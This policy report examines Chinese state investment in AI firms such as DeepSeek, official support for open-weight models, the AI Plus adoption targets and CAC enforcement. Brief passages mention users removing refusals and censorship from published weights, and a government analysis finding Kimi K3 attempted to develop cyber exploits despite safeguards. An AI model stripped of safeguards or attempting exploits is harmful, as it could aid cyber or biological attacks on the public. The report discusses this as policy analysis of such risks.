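### The National AI Industry Investment Fund

The state registered a separate fund for AI, the National AI Industry Investment Fund, on 17 January 2025, days after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports. MIIT and the Ministry of Finance set it up with 60.06 billion yuan and a 13-year term, and Guozhi Investment manages it. The third phase of the Big Fund is the only limited partner and supplies 60 billion yuan, so the AI fund starts with almost no private money. That 60 billion is already part of the Big Fund's 344 billion, so adding the two figures counts it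 twice.

On 19 October 2026 the MIIT official Wei Wei said that the fund had invested in a number of high-quality projects, but gave no names or amounts. Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) identified three disclosed direct investments, all in developers of large models. The longest available list, in the investment blog Zhantou Guancha's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), draws on company registrations and press reports and has about 16 investments. The table includes some of these, along with a chip designer reported in National Business Daily's *国家人工智能产业基金入股艾捷科芯* (2026).

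| Company | Business | Reported investment |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Language models | About 980m yuan for 0.28% |
| Kling AI, part of Kuaishou | Video generation | 1.4bn yuan for about 1.14% |
| Moonshot AI | The Kimi language models | Part of a $3.5bn round |
| iFlytek | Speech and language models | 0.80% |
| Chaitin Tech | AI security | 8.95% |
| Deep Robotics | Robots | 3.81% |
| Beijing Aijie Kexin | Chip design | Size of stake not reported |

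The blog puts the fund's disclosed spending after 21 months at about 5.4 billion yuan, less than a tenth of its size. Actual spending may be higher, because companies do not always publish what an investor paid. Accounts of the fund's role in the Moonshot deal differ. The blog says it led the round, Caixin says it took part, and *‘키미 K3 흥행’ 중국 문샷AI, 투자금 5조원 끌어모았다* (Min, 2026) cites a report that it was a major investor.

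The fund is supposed to help young companies, but its best-known investments are in large ones. Moonshot was worth $35 billion after its funding round, and the fund's investment valued Kling at about 123 billion yuan. The chip designer, founded in August 2023, fits the stated purpose better.

### DeepSeek's 2026 funding

DeepSeek long refused outside money and relied on its founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund. In June 2026 it raised more than 50 billion yuan, mainly to pay for computing power, research and staff. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) lists 20 billion from Liang, 10 billion from the internet company Tencent and 5 billion from the battery maker CATL. The retailer JD.com, the games company NetEase and the investment firm IDG Capital each put in 3 billion. The national AI fund contributed about 1 billion, or 2 per cent of the total.

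The state had considered a much larger role. In May, journalists reported that the Big Fund was in talks to lead the round, according to The Next Web's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round*. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* cites people familiar with the deal who said the AI fund had also planned at one point to lead the round. They did not explain why the plans shrank, but Liang's wish to keep control may be one reason.

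DeepSeek never announced the round, and Reuters could not independently verify the terms, but there is some public evidence of the price. In July the luggage maker Anhui Korrun told the stock exchange that a fund it had invested in paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265 per cent of DeepSeek, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. That values the company at 350.88 billion yuan. At this valuation, a 0.28 per cent stake is worth 982 million yuan, which matches Caixin's figure for the state fund. This match is weaker evidence if the blog calculated the percentage from the price. Still, several outlets agree that the state fund took part and on roughly how much it paid.

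The state fund got better terms than the other outside investors, who had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, have no votes, and cannot sell for five years. The state fund invested directly and kept its voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* adds that the state fund is exempt from the five-year limit.

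The fund's votes give it very little formal power. Liang owned nearly 90 per cent of DeepSeek before the round, was the largest investor in the round and manages the partnership that holds most of the outside money. He can outvote the fund, which holds 0.28 per cent, on any ordinary decision.

DeepSeek raised more money in October. The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race*, a Reuters report, put the second round at about 100 billion yuan, twice the original target, with CATL and Tencent among the biggest investors. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* says that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions also invested. DeepSeek has hired a bank to prepare for a possible listing in Shanghai, which would give its investors a way to sell their shares.

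### What ownership does to restraint

The Interim Measures exempt research and internal use, so a shareholder can learn about a model before the CAC does. Guozhi Investment could ask DeepSeek what its unreleased models can do, warn the ministries, and privately press Liang to delay their release. There is no public sign that the fund has used its position this way, and it would need people who could judge DeepSeek's answers.

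The Asset's article argues that a government with a stake in an AI company has a conflict of interest and may hesitate to act against the company, including on safety. The state's direct financial interest in DeepSeek is small, however. If DeepSeek lost half its value, the AI fund would lose about 490 million yuan, less than 1 per cent of its capital, which Beijing could easily afford to lose to prevent a catastrophe.

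A slowdown of the whole industry would be much more expensive, because it would reduce the value of holdings across many state funds, and local officials would have to explain the losses. During the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, foreign and private investors supplied more of Chinese technology companies' funding than they do now and could bear more of the losses. The state has since replaced many of them, so a similar campaign against AI companies would damage more of its own investments.

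The CAC also has a conflict of interest, because it regulates an industry in which its own fund owns shares. In 2017 its Party office and the Ministry of Finance founded the China Internet Investment Fund, which was planned at 100 billion yuan and has received 30.1 billion. Zhantou Guancha counts at least 36 AI companies among the fund's 100 investments, including the model developers ModelBest and Shengshu. The CAC has still kept its political controls on chatbots, so ownership evidently does not stop the state from regulating something the leadership cares about. Ownership may be a greater obstacle to regulating a catastrophic risk that officials consider remote, because the financial loss would be certain and the benefit hard to prove.

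None of the investment terms reported so far concerns catastrophic risk. In the DeepSeek round they cover votes, control and the right to sell, and in Guangzhou they cover the government's share and the minimum return. Guidance funds commonly restrict where a company is located or which technology it works on. The full contracts are private, so one could contain a safety clause. Fortune (2026) and Mint report that Liang told investors he would put research ahead of short-term commercialisation, keep developing open-source models and pursue artificial general intelligence, which could match or surpass human thinking. The state fund invested anyway, and no report suggests that it asked for safeguards in return.

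A state fund could easily write its contracts to hold back part of its money until outside experts had tested whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon, just as investors often pay in stages as a company reaches commercial targets.

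## Official support for open-weight models after DeepSeek-R1

Liang's promise to keep publishing DeepSeek's models fitted official policy. For years before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Chinese officials had encouraged open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change, to make the country less dependent on foreign technology. They only later extended this support to language models.

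### Open source before R1

American sanctions had shown how quickly Chinese users could lose a foreign product. *China bets on open-source technologies to boost domestic innovation* (Arcesati and Meinhardt, 2021) describes how Huawei lost its licence for Google's Android system in May 2019 and put more effort into its own operating system. In June 2020, students at universities that the United States had blacklisted lost access to MATLAB, a program for engineering calculations. According to MERICS (2021), a German research institute, MIIT chose the Chinese site Gitee that August as the country's alternative to GitHub, the American site where programmers share code. China's 2021 five-year plan encouraged institutions to open their code. OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, writes that open source spreads the cost and risk of new technology and helps China replace foreign code that its users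 cannot control.

None of this committed the state to open-weight language models. Many Chinese developers began with Meta's open-weight Llama. The leading companies disagreed about openness. Baidu's chief executive argued for proprietary models, and Zhipu, a Tsinghua University spinoff also known as Z.ai, still kept its flagship model closed in 2024.

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that the number of Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025. Luong notes that this growth coincided with state funding and policy support, which does not prove that the state caused it. The Chinese government claimed 1,509 open models by July 2025. Such totals depend heavily on whether they include modified copies of other developers' models.

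### The political reception of R1

DeepSeek published R1 around noon on 20 January 2025. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, then went to Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing, for a symposium with Premier Li Qiang. The Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng joins premier's roundtable* (2025) says the premier wanted comments on his draft annual work report. Liang was one of nine speakers, according to a Reuters profile in Business Recorder. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, says he was the only guest from a company that makes large language models.

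*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) connects the invitation to the attention that DeepSeek's previous model, V3, had received since December. The invitation was probably not a response to R1, which had just come out. The wider shock came a week after the symposium, when the chip company Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in US stock market history. The Carnegie Endowment observed that China's leaders seemed surprised by their own developers' success.

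On 17 February, Xi Jinping met private entrepreneurs, including Liang. The main state media named only some of the guests, but an account run by the state broadcaster confirmed that Liang attended, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek founder confirmed in the meeting with Xi*. Fortune (2025) lists the six executives who spoke, among them the heads of Huawei, the car maker BYD and the agricultural company New Hope. The meeting therefore signalled support for private business in general and is weak evidence that Xi had a view on open weights.

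Local governments adopted DeepSeek's models within weeks. China Daily counted at least eight cities by mid-February, including Hohhot, which planned to start with its complaints hotline. District officials used the models for tasks from proofreading to finding lost people, according to the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek drives AI adoption by local Chinese governments from Shenzhen to Kunshan* (2025). By late March at least 72 local governments had deployed them, though *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) found that the uses were still limited. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) cites procurement documents showing that the Chinese military is also adopting DeepSeek.

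Open weights made this easier because a city could run the model on its own government cloud. Many did, according to Sixth Tone's *As DeepSeek Expands, China’s Cities Roll Out ‘AI Public Servants’*. The Cyberspace Administration of China later issued its *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, which encourage government offices to use AI but warn them against careless adoption, and urge lower-level offices to use the same systems as the offices above them.

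Open source also became more prominent in national documents. The State Council's AI Plus policy of August 2025 encourages universities to give students credit for open-source work, and Xi endorsed "open source and openness" in his July 2026 speech. The phrase comes from the 2017 plan and still covers more than open-weight models. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* notes that state media have applied it to datasets, cloud computing and chip designs. Officials could therefore restrict the release of frontier models without abandoning the slogan. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reports that the five-year plan approved in March 2026 promotes open-source systems in a line that does not mention AI.

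### What the state contributed

DeepSeek appears to have built R1 with what Meinhardt and colleagues call "limited — if any — direct state support". The national AI fund did not invest until about 17 months after R1's release.

The state helped indirectly. Its universities and research grants trained many of the engineers Chinese AI companies depend on, and it supported the construction of computing centres. This help would have been just as useful to a company that kept its models closed.

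It is less clear how much the state has paid for open models since then. Luong writes that governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in open-source AI. ChinaTalk found in April 2026 that money for open-source development "hasn't materialized". Both can be right, because a few million would cover little of the cost of training a frontier model.

Official praise may have influenced some later releases. Alibaba had kept its Qwen3.7 model closed, but on 19 July 2026, two days after Xi's speech, it said that Qwen3.8 would be open. The Strategist says the speech was the likely reason. But Alibaba also had a commercial motive. Webster notes that the company sought a share of the revenue from outside companies that host the model.

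### Why open release suits the state

Open weights bring Chinese technology to users abroad. From August 2024 to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, compared with 15.8 per cent for American developers. By the end of 2025, developers had uploaded more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen as the basis for its own language model. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because some people never run the models they download and a company may serve millions of customers from a single copy.

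Some Chinese scholars hope that foreign adoption of Chinese models will bring political influence. According to Cheung and Wang (2026) in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, the law professor Zhang Huibin expects countries that adopt the models to "naturally accept" the accompanying technical standards and rules. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares the strategy to Huawei's expansion in telecoms, with companies giving away the model and selling the services around it. The influence would come mostly from those services, because a government that runs the weights on its own computers does not need the developer's permission to keep using them.

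Open models also spread AI within China. A manufacturer can adapt a small one to inspect products on an assembly line without paying a licence fee. Government offices, banks and the armed forces can run a model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut them off. Cheung and Wang argue that open weights therefore fit Beijing's broad idea of security (*anquan*), which includes independence from foreign technology. On this view, publishing a model can improve security even if it makes misuse easier.

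The third benefit is that open weights partly offset American chip controls. Liang told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power, according to an account posted on GitHub that Cheung and Wang cite. If a company publishes its weights, developers around the world can improve the model at their own expense, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to it. Washington can block chip exports, but as of August 2026 it had no legal means of controlling published weights.

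Cheap open models also threaten American companies' revenue, and *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) counts this among the motives for China's strategy. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens (short pieces of text), compared with $4.81 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, although the two had the same score on a composite index of ability.

Sources disagree about whether the state planned the release of open-weight models. Cheung and Wang call open weights a calculated strategy, whereas a commentary in *Fortune* (2026) attributes them to private companies adapting to a shortage of chips. Companies published strong models before the leadership praised them, which supports the commentary's account of how the practice began. Since 2025, however, officials have adopted open weights as part of China's diplomacy and industrial policy.

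### Why companies give models away

Companies release open-weight models partly to build their reputation. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said R1 changed his company's mind by showing that a developer could become famous through open release and still earn money from related services. He added that American customers "just don't accept your API" if it comes from a Chinese company, since using an API means sending their data to the developer. With open weights, they can keep the data on their own machines. Publishing strong models also helps a little-known company recruit researchers and attract investors.

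A shortage of computing power is another reason to publish weights. A start-up has to divide its chips between training the next model and serving customers. If it publishes the weights, other companies can serve some of those customers on their own chips. Luong cites an estimate that China's major cloud companies invested less than $40 billion in 2025, compared with at least $350 billion for four American technology companies. Another estimate put Chinese spending at up to $98 billion.

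The disadvantage of open-weight models is lost revenue. In spring 2026 Alibaba and Zhipu each released a model only as a paid service, and ChinaTalk concluded that Chinese companies could no longer afford to give away their best work. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed. Moonshot technicians told The Strategist that the company's research team favoured open models while its marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed ones.

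Several companies nonetheless published flagship models that summer. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July. Lv (2026) reports in *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* that on 13 August DeepSeek launched the official version of its open V4 Pro and Alibaba released Qwen3.8's weights.

### Why the censors tolerated it

Webster argues that officials are confident, probably with good reason, that open models will not endanger Party rule. People can run these models without the filters and monitoring of a public service, which seems to threaten censorship. But to reach a large audience online, people in China have to pass several layers of identity checks and surveillance, so the state could probably trace an AI-assisted campaign. He also points to the political limits trained into the weights and the high cost of running the largest models.

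Webster presents this as a hypothesis, based on conversations with Chinese and foreign experts. It doesn't rest on a statement by the censors, so each part is worth checking against the models companies have released.

The state can rely on hardware costs to prevent private use only for the largest models. A model with *N* parameters, each stored in *b* bytes, takes up *N* × *b* bytes of memory. The figures in this table are based on two bytes per parameter and exclude the extra memory used while the model is running.

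| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest reduced version of R1 | 1.5 billion | 3 gigabytes |
| Largest reduced version of R1 | 70 billion | 140 gigabytes |
| Full R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 gigabytes |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 gigabytes |

An ordinary laptop can hold the smallest of these models. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would reduce the 70-billion-parameter version to 35 gigabytes, small enough for a powerful desktop computer. The smaller models are less capable, but writing a political leaflet does not require a frontier model.

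Various investigations have found that users can also remove the censorship built into the weights of Chinese models fairly easily, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Once one person has done so, they can share the modified copy, and others can use it without any special skill.

Surveillance is the strongest part of the argument. A dissident who runs an uncensored model on a laptop still has to send the output to other people, and the platforms that reach many Chinese readers are closely monitored. AI makes political writing easier to produce, but a shortage of writing never kept dissidents from reaching the public.

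If Webster is right, the censors tolerate open weights because they can control what happens after a model produces its text. That control does not protect against catastrophic misuse, such as biological or cyber attacks. A person who wants help making a pathogen needs only one useful answer, does not have to publish it, and may live in a country where the CAC has no power. The censors' tolerance is therefore weak evidence that open release is safe.

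### Weights that cannot be recalled

A company that discovers a danger in a closed model can change the model, restrict access or shut it down. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can only stop distributing its own copy. Others may already have copied and altered the files, and neither the developer nor the regulator can see where the files went. A user can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

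Developers sometimes publish safety information after they release a model's weights. DeepSeek published a technical report on R1 two days after releasing the model, but published a 12-page safety report only with a later, peer-reviewed version. According to Webster, a joint US–UK government analysis in 2026 found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyber exploits. The analysis also rated the offensive cyber abilities of recent Chinese models well below those of the best American ones.

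Leading Chinese open models are roughly six months behind American ones, by a common Silicon Valley estimate, and this gap may reassure Beijing. Chinese experts told Webster that the Americans would therefore probably encounter any extraordinary danger first. Chinese officials could then block the next release or require specific safeguards. But this only works if the danger becomes obvious within those six months. If people discovered it a year later, a Chinese model with the same ability might already be on thousands of computers, while the American company could still switch off its own.

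Webster thinks Beijing would intervene if security risks it could not mitigate outweighed the economic and reputational benefits of open-weight models. A demonstration that a model could help create a pathogen might persuade the leadership to act. So might a major cyberattack involving a Chinese model, which could bring the kind of blame China faced over Covid. Even then, he thinks officials might settle for removing dangerous material from training data or requiring models to refuse certain requests.

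### The Chinese debate to mid-2026

Chinese experts have discussed these problems openly. In May 2026 the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on open source, where Gu Lingyun of Peking University warned that nobody can take back model weights once they are published. But he also called open models digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty.

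At the same meeting, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Developers could release basic, general-purpose technology after a filing. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and would be subject to export controls. Developers would generally not publish core technology that affects national security, or would do so only within strict limits. Under these categories, a state could keep a model at home because it is dangerous or because it is valuable.

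The scholar Huang Li's proposal is more clearly about preventing catastrophe. She wants a list of models that companies may not publish, including any that could help someone work out how to make biological or chemical weapons, or whose published parameters could be used to find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Her research had state funding, but her proposal is not official policy. It would require a reliable test for these abilities, and the filing standards for chatbots do not contain one.

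Some people in the industry were less worried. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang in July 2026 that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little. He argued that most people lack the computing power to threaten China's national security with them, and that the United States, which has enough, already has stronger models. This is a reasonable answer to fears about a hostile state, but it is less convincing about a small group with rented computers, which might do great harm without running the model on a large scale.

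Others expected a mixture of open and closed models. Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder, wrote in the *People's Daily* in 2025 that the industry should use open and closed source as "two legs", partly to safeguard national security. The chair's statement from a high-level meeting at the World AI Conference in July 2026 called open source important but asked governments to respect companies' choices.

Foreign observers doubted the policy would last. Meinhardt and colleagues had warned in December 2025 that a serious incident or national security threat could end official support quickly. The doubts grew after April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, and limited access to selected organisations. Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told the reporter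 Shen (2026) that as Chinese open models approached similar levels of cyber and biological risk, Beijing might also decide they were too dangerous to release. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) cautioned that officials could misjudge which models were safe because they lacked reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities.

By early July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on their most advanced models. It proposed export controls about three months later.

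## The AI Plus initiative and its adoption targets

The government announced the AI Plus initiative in 2024. On 26 August 2025, while officials were promoting open-weight models, it also set national targets for the use of AI. The targets are in the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), a set of "opinions" that instruct ministries and provincial governments.

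The State Council's AI Plus guidelines divide the work into six areas. In science, researchers are to build large scientific models and turn discoveries into products faster. Industry covers factories, farms and services, and consumption ranges from AI phones and cars to companion apps. Under "people's livelihoods", the State Council wants virtual teachers, AI-assisted diagnosis, and agents in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. Governance includes automated paperwork, public tenders, policing and the identification of online information, so censors are among the intended users. Global cooperation mostly means open-source technology and help for developing countries.

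The State Council aims for the use of "new generation smart terminal devices" and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It also aims for China to have fully entered the stage of an intelligent economy and society by 2035, but gives no number for this goal.

### What the percentages measure

The opinions do not define what the 70 per cent is a percentage of. Their examples of smart devices include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots and wearables, but the United States Studies Centre in Sydney notes that there is no guidance on how to measure the devices' spread.

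Observers have therefore interpreted the target differently. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*, it meant that more than 70 per cent of people in China would use these products. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) described the 2030 target as integrating AI into 90 per cent of the economy. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Stocks Jump After China Issues Guideline* listed "other applications" alongside the devices and agents.

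The choice of measure can decide whether China meets the target. This table uses an invented town with 1,000 residents and 100 companies.

| Possible measure | Count | Rate | Above 70%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents who own a device with AI features | 750 | 75% | Yes |
| Residents who use those features every month | 400 | 40% | No |
| Residents who let an agent carry out tasks | 150 | 15% | No |
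| Companies that have tried an AI tool | 72 | 72% | Yes |
| Companies that use AI in their daily work | 20 | 20% | No |

None of these measures depends on how capable the AI is, so China could reach 70 per cent with models far behind the frontier.

Rebecca Arcesati calls the targets aspirational in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*. She cites observers who see the targets as Beijing's signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts.

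### From the State Council to the provinces

The NDRC coordinates the initiative, and ministries write plans for their own sectors. The NDRC and National Energy Administration's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025) came two weeks after the opinions. MIIT completed its manufacturing plan in December. Five agencies issued the Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026) in April. MIIT published a software plan in October, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026).

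| Sector | Deadline | Numerical targets |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2027 | At least 5 specialised large models and 10 demonstration projects; 100 typical uses; 100 technical standards |
| Manufacturing | 2027 | 3 to 5 general-purpose large models in deep use; 500 typical uses; 100 industrial datasets; 1,000 benchmark companies |
| Education | 2030 | None among the overall aims |
| Software | 2028 | AI development platforms at more than 20,000 large software companies; 100 flagship agent applications |

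These targets mostly count projects and products, which are easier to check than a national rate of use.

The energy plan shows how the central government passes the initiative down to provinces and state-owned companies. In November 2025 the National Energy Administration asked provincial governments and state-owned companies to propose projects. Shortlisted projects could receive state funding and help shape industry standards, according to Dialogue Earth's *China seeks scalable AI models to support power sector*. In May 2026 the agency published a first batch of 51 uses for AI, about half the number in the plan, as Seetao's *China releases first batch of 51 "AI+" high-value energy scenarios* (2026) reports.

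Under the order, the education ministry will add AI to teachers' qualification exams, according to CGTN (2026), and wants software to grade homework and answer pupils' questions. CSET adds that the plan would use AI to decide where to build schools and to make classroom surveillance more effective.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, made AI Plus a top national priority until 2030. Provinces then write their own plans. According to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), Chongqing, a municipality with the rank of a province, has issued a five-year AI plan that concentrates on industry-specific agents and "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines. The State Council tells regions to adapt the initiative to local conditions, so Chongqing can choose uses that suit its industries.

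### What an official gains or loses by waiting

Suppose a provincial energy official has an AI power grid management system ready for the national shortlist, but his engineers want six more months to test it in simulated storms. If he waits, the province may miss the shortlist and the funding, and his superiors may have one fewer project to count. Nobody would know if the extra tests had prevented an accident.

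An official who cared only about his career would wait if:

*p* × *L* > *R*

Here *p* is the chance that the extra tests prevent a serious failure, *L* is the official's loss from that failure, and *R* is his reward for being on time. If *p* is 1 per cent, *L* is 50 and *R* is 1, waiting gains him 0.5 on average but loses him the reward of 1, so he goes ahead. If the public's loss from the failure would be 10,000 on the same scale, waiting would gain the public 100 on average. The official can lose his job only once, however many people are harmed, so his interests diverge most from the public's when the possible harm is catastrophic.

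A target increases *R*. The State Council may also have reduced *L*, because its opinions call for better "trial-and-error and fault tolerance" in managing AI applications. The passage makes no exception for systems whose failure could kill people, though such tolerance makes sense for a chatbot that performs poorly.

The pressure to meet the targets is limited because the opinions set no penalty for missing them, and officials can respond to a vague target with little effort. The US-China Business Council's *Implications of the AI+ Manufacturing Initiative* warns of "performative adoption". For example, a city might put a chatbot on its website and then neglect it, which would waste money but endanger few people.

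Delaying adoption can also lead to deaths. The NDRC gives priority to mining, work at height and disaster response, where machines could replace people in dangerous jobs. A target that brings driverless trucks into a coal mine sooner might prevent more deaths than it causes.

### The safety passages

The main safety passages come near the end of the opinions. One calls for better AI laws and ethical rules, and for officials to "optimize" security assessments and filing. The next lists risks such as opaque models, hallucinations (false answers that sound plausible) and algorithmic bias, and calls on officials to "establish and improve AI technology monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response systems".

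Such systems could help in a catastrophe, but the State Council does not say which emergencies it means. These emergencies may involve forbidden content, as Sheehan cautioned about similar wording. The passage does not mention weapons or an AI that people cannot stop. Elsewhere in the opinions, the State Council calls for AI to be "controllable" but does not explain the word.

The safety passages are also vague about who must act. They refer to government guidance and industry self-discipline but name no agency, whereas the closing instructions put the NDRC in charge of coordination and tell every region to deliver "tangible results". A regulator could perhaps cite the words on emergency response to justify halting a deployment, but the opinions don't require it to do so or specify how serious a danger would have to be.

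The energy plan describes uses of AI in much more detail than safeguards. Under the plan, AI would help control the grid, handle extreme emergencies and improve the automatic start-up and shutdown of nuclear power systems. Local energy departments and state companies must "accelerate" this work, but they need only "explore" a system of security governance. The plan also calls for research into secure models whose decisions people can explain. It does not require an independent test before AI takes over a control task, though the ordinary safety rules for power plants presumably still apply.

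MIIT's guidelines for manufacturers "encourage" regular tests of industrial models for hallucination, accuracy and robustness. They also advise companies to filter the inputs and outputs of AI systems. The ministry promises to develop standards for evaluation and emergency response. Its plan for self-driving cars combines safety assessments with trials of market access, so the ministry was willing to link testing to deployment where the danger was familiar.

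The manufacturing plan promotes AI that designs enzymes and helps create industrial strains of microbes, but its security provisions do not mention that someone might use similar tools to make a pathogen. Three agencies addressed the risks of AI agents separately in May 2026.

The Five-Year Plan pays more attention to safety than its predecessor did. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, finds substantive content on safety and governance, whereas the previous plan contained a brief reference. The Star reports that the draft emphasised "orderly" development.

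### Progress by late 2026

The national adoption figures come from the government and are hard to reconcile. Xinhua reported in December 2026 that, according to the NDRC, AI's "penetration rate" in key industries had passed 80 per cent. The MIIT official Wei Wei put adoption among larger manufacturers at just over 30 per cent, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). Neither report explains how its figure was calculated, but both could be right if the NDRC counts any use of AI, or if other key industries are well ahead of manufacturing.

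Neither figure measures the 70 per cent target for devices and agents. The closest official number is for shipments of smart devices, including AI phones and computers, which exceeded 100 million in the first half of 2026. Giving 70 per cent of China's roughly 1.4 billion people one device each would take about 980 million devices, or nearly five years of shipments at that rate. It could take longer because some people own several devices. But companies can add agents to existing phones, and the target would be easier to meet if it counted those users.

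Global Times also reports that the core AI industry has passed 1.2 trillion yuan. That exceeds the target the 2017 plan set for 2030, though the industry still has no agreed definition.

Officials also count facilities. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) cites the NDRC's figure of more than 10,000 advanced smart factories, which use AI for tasks such as inspecting products and diagnosing faults. Xinhua reports more than 30 national pilot bases, which test AI applications and develop standards for them. These totals are a poor measure of the benefits. Arcesati suggests that productivity per worker would be a better measure than the number of robots.

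Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's Development Research Center, told China Daily that the main obstacles in manufacturing were strict requirements for data and reliability, the variety of production settings, and cost, rather than large AI models themselves. Factory managers who refuse to install unreliable systems limit the rush to adopt AI, even if no regulator intervenes. Their caution works best against failures that would cost the factory money, and offers little protection against someone elsewhere using the same model to plan an attack.

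Some advisers want slower adoption in sensitive fields. Zhu Keli, who heads the China Institute of New Economy, told Xinhua that mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics could adopt AI first, but that schools, healthcare and public administration should not rush.

### Adoption and frontier capability

Arcesati contrasts China's focus on using AI in particular sectors with the billions Americans are spending to pursue superintelligence. The targets support the view that adoption is China's main aim, since the State Council set percentages for use but none for model capability. The South China Morning Post noted that the opinions stop short of pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI).

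The Five-Year Plan mentions AGI, but speaks only of "exploring pathways" to it. According to aisafetychina, this cautious wording implies neither a near-term timeline nor confidence in any one approach. The Caixin commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers were doing so well.

There is also evidence of greater ambition. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, although the Chinese term can also mean "general AI" and does not always carry the same associations as the English one. The South China Morning Post thought that the State Council's emphasis on basic capabilities pointed well beyond immediate applications. The council's opinions call for new model architectures,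 more efficient training, better AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which applications such as inspecting factory parts do not need. The state AI fund has also invested in DeepSeek, which is pursuing AGI.

China's focus on adoption may partly reflect a shortage of chips. Because China cannot train as many large models as the United States, it has good reason to get more use out of the ones it has, and its priorities might change if it had more computing power. The targets show what Beijing wants officials to deliver now, but they are weaker evidence of its long-term ambitions for the technology.

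If Beijing's priority is widespread use, it could restrict a few frontier models and still meet its targets, because most factories and schools can use less capable ones. China would then give up less by restricting those models than a country whose strategy depended on superintelligence. But once power grids and hospitals depend on AI, switching off a faulty model could disrupt essential services, so officials would have a new reason to leave it running.

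## Enforcement against AI services, 2023 to 2026

The CAC and its local offices were taking AI products offline while ministries were setting targets for AI use. In the first phase of their 2026 campaign, they dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents. The cases they have published since 2023 mostly concern missing filings, missing labels, fraud and sexual content, and none concerns a model that might cause a catastrophe.

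### From a summons to a fine

A case can start with a complaint, an official search of the internet or a platform's check of its own services. In 2026 Jiangsu province opened a channel for complaints about five kinds of AI violation, and Guangdong combined automated searches with human review and site visits, according to the CAC's notice of 6 July 2026.

The regulator often begins by summoning the company to a meeting, or *yuetan* (约谈), where officials explain the problem and tell managers to fix it. It can also order a correction and issue a formal warning. Harsher measures include removal from app stores, a fine, suspension and closure. Officials can impose several measures at once.

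The 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms sets typical penalties. A company that fails to publish how its algorithm works may receive a warning, public criticism and a deadline for correction. If it refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious, the regulator can stop it from posting new information and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. Mondaq's review of 2025 found no company punished for this.

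The CAC takes a similar approach to AI services. In its notice of 2 September 2026, it reserved warnings, fines, removal and closure for services that refused to correct their violations. A company that cooperates quickly may therefore avoid a fine.

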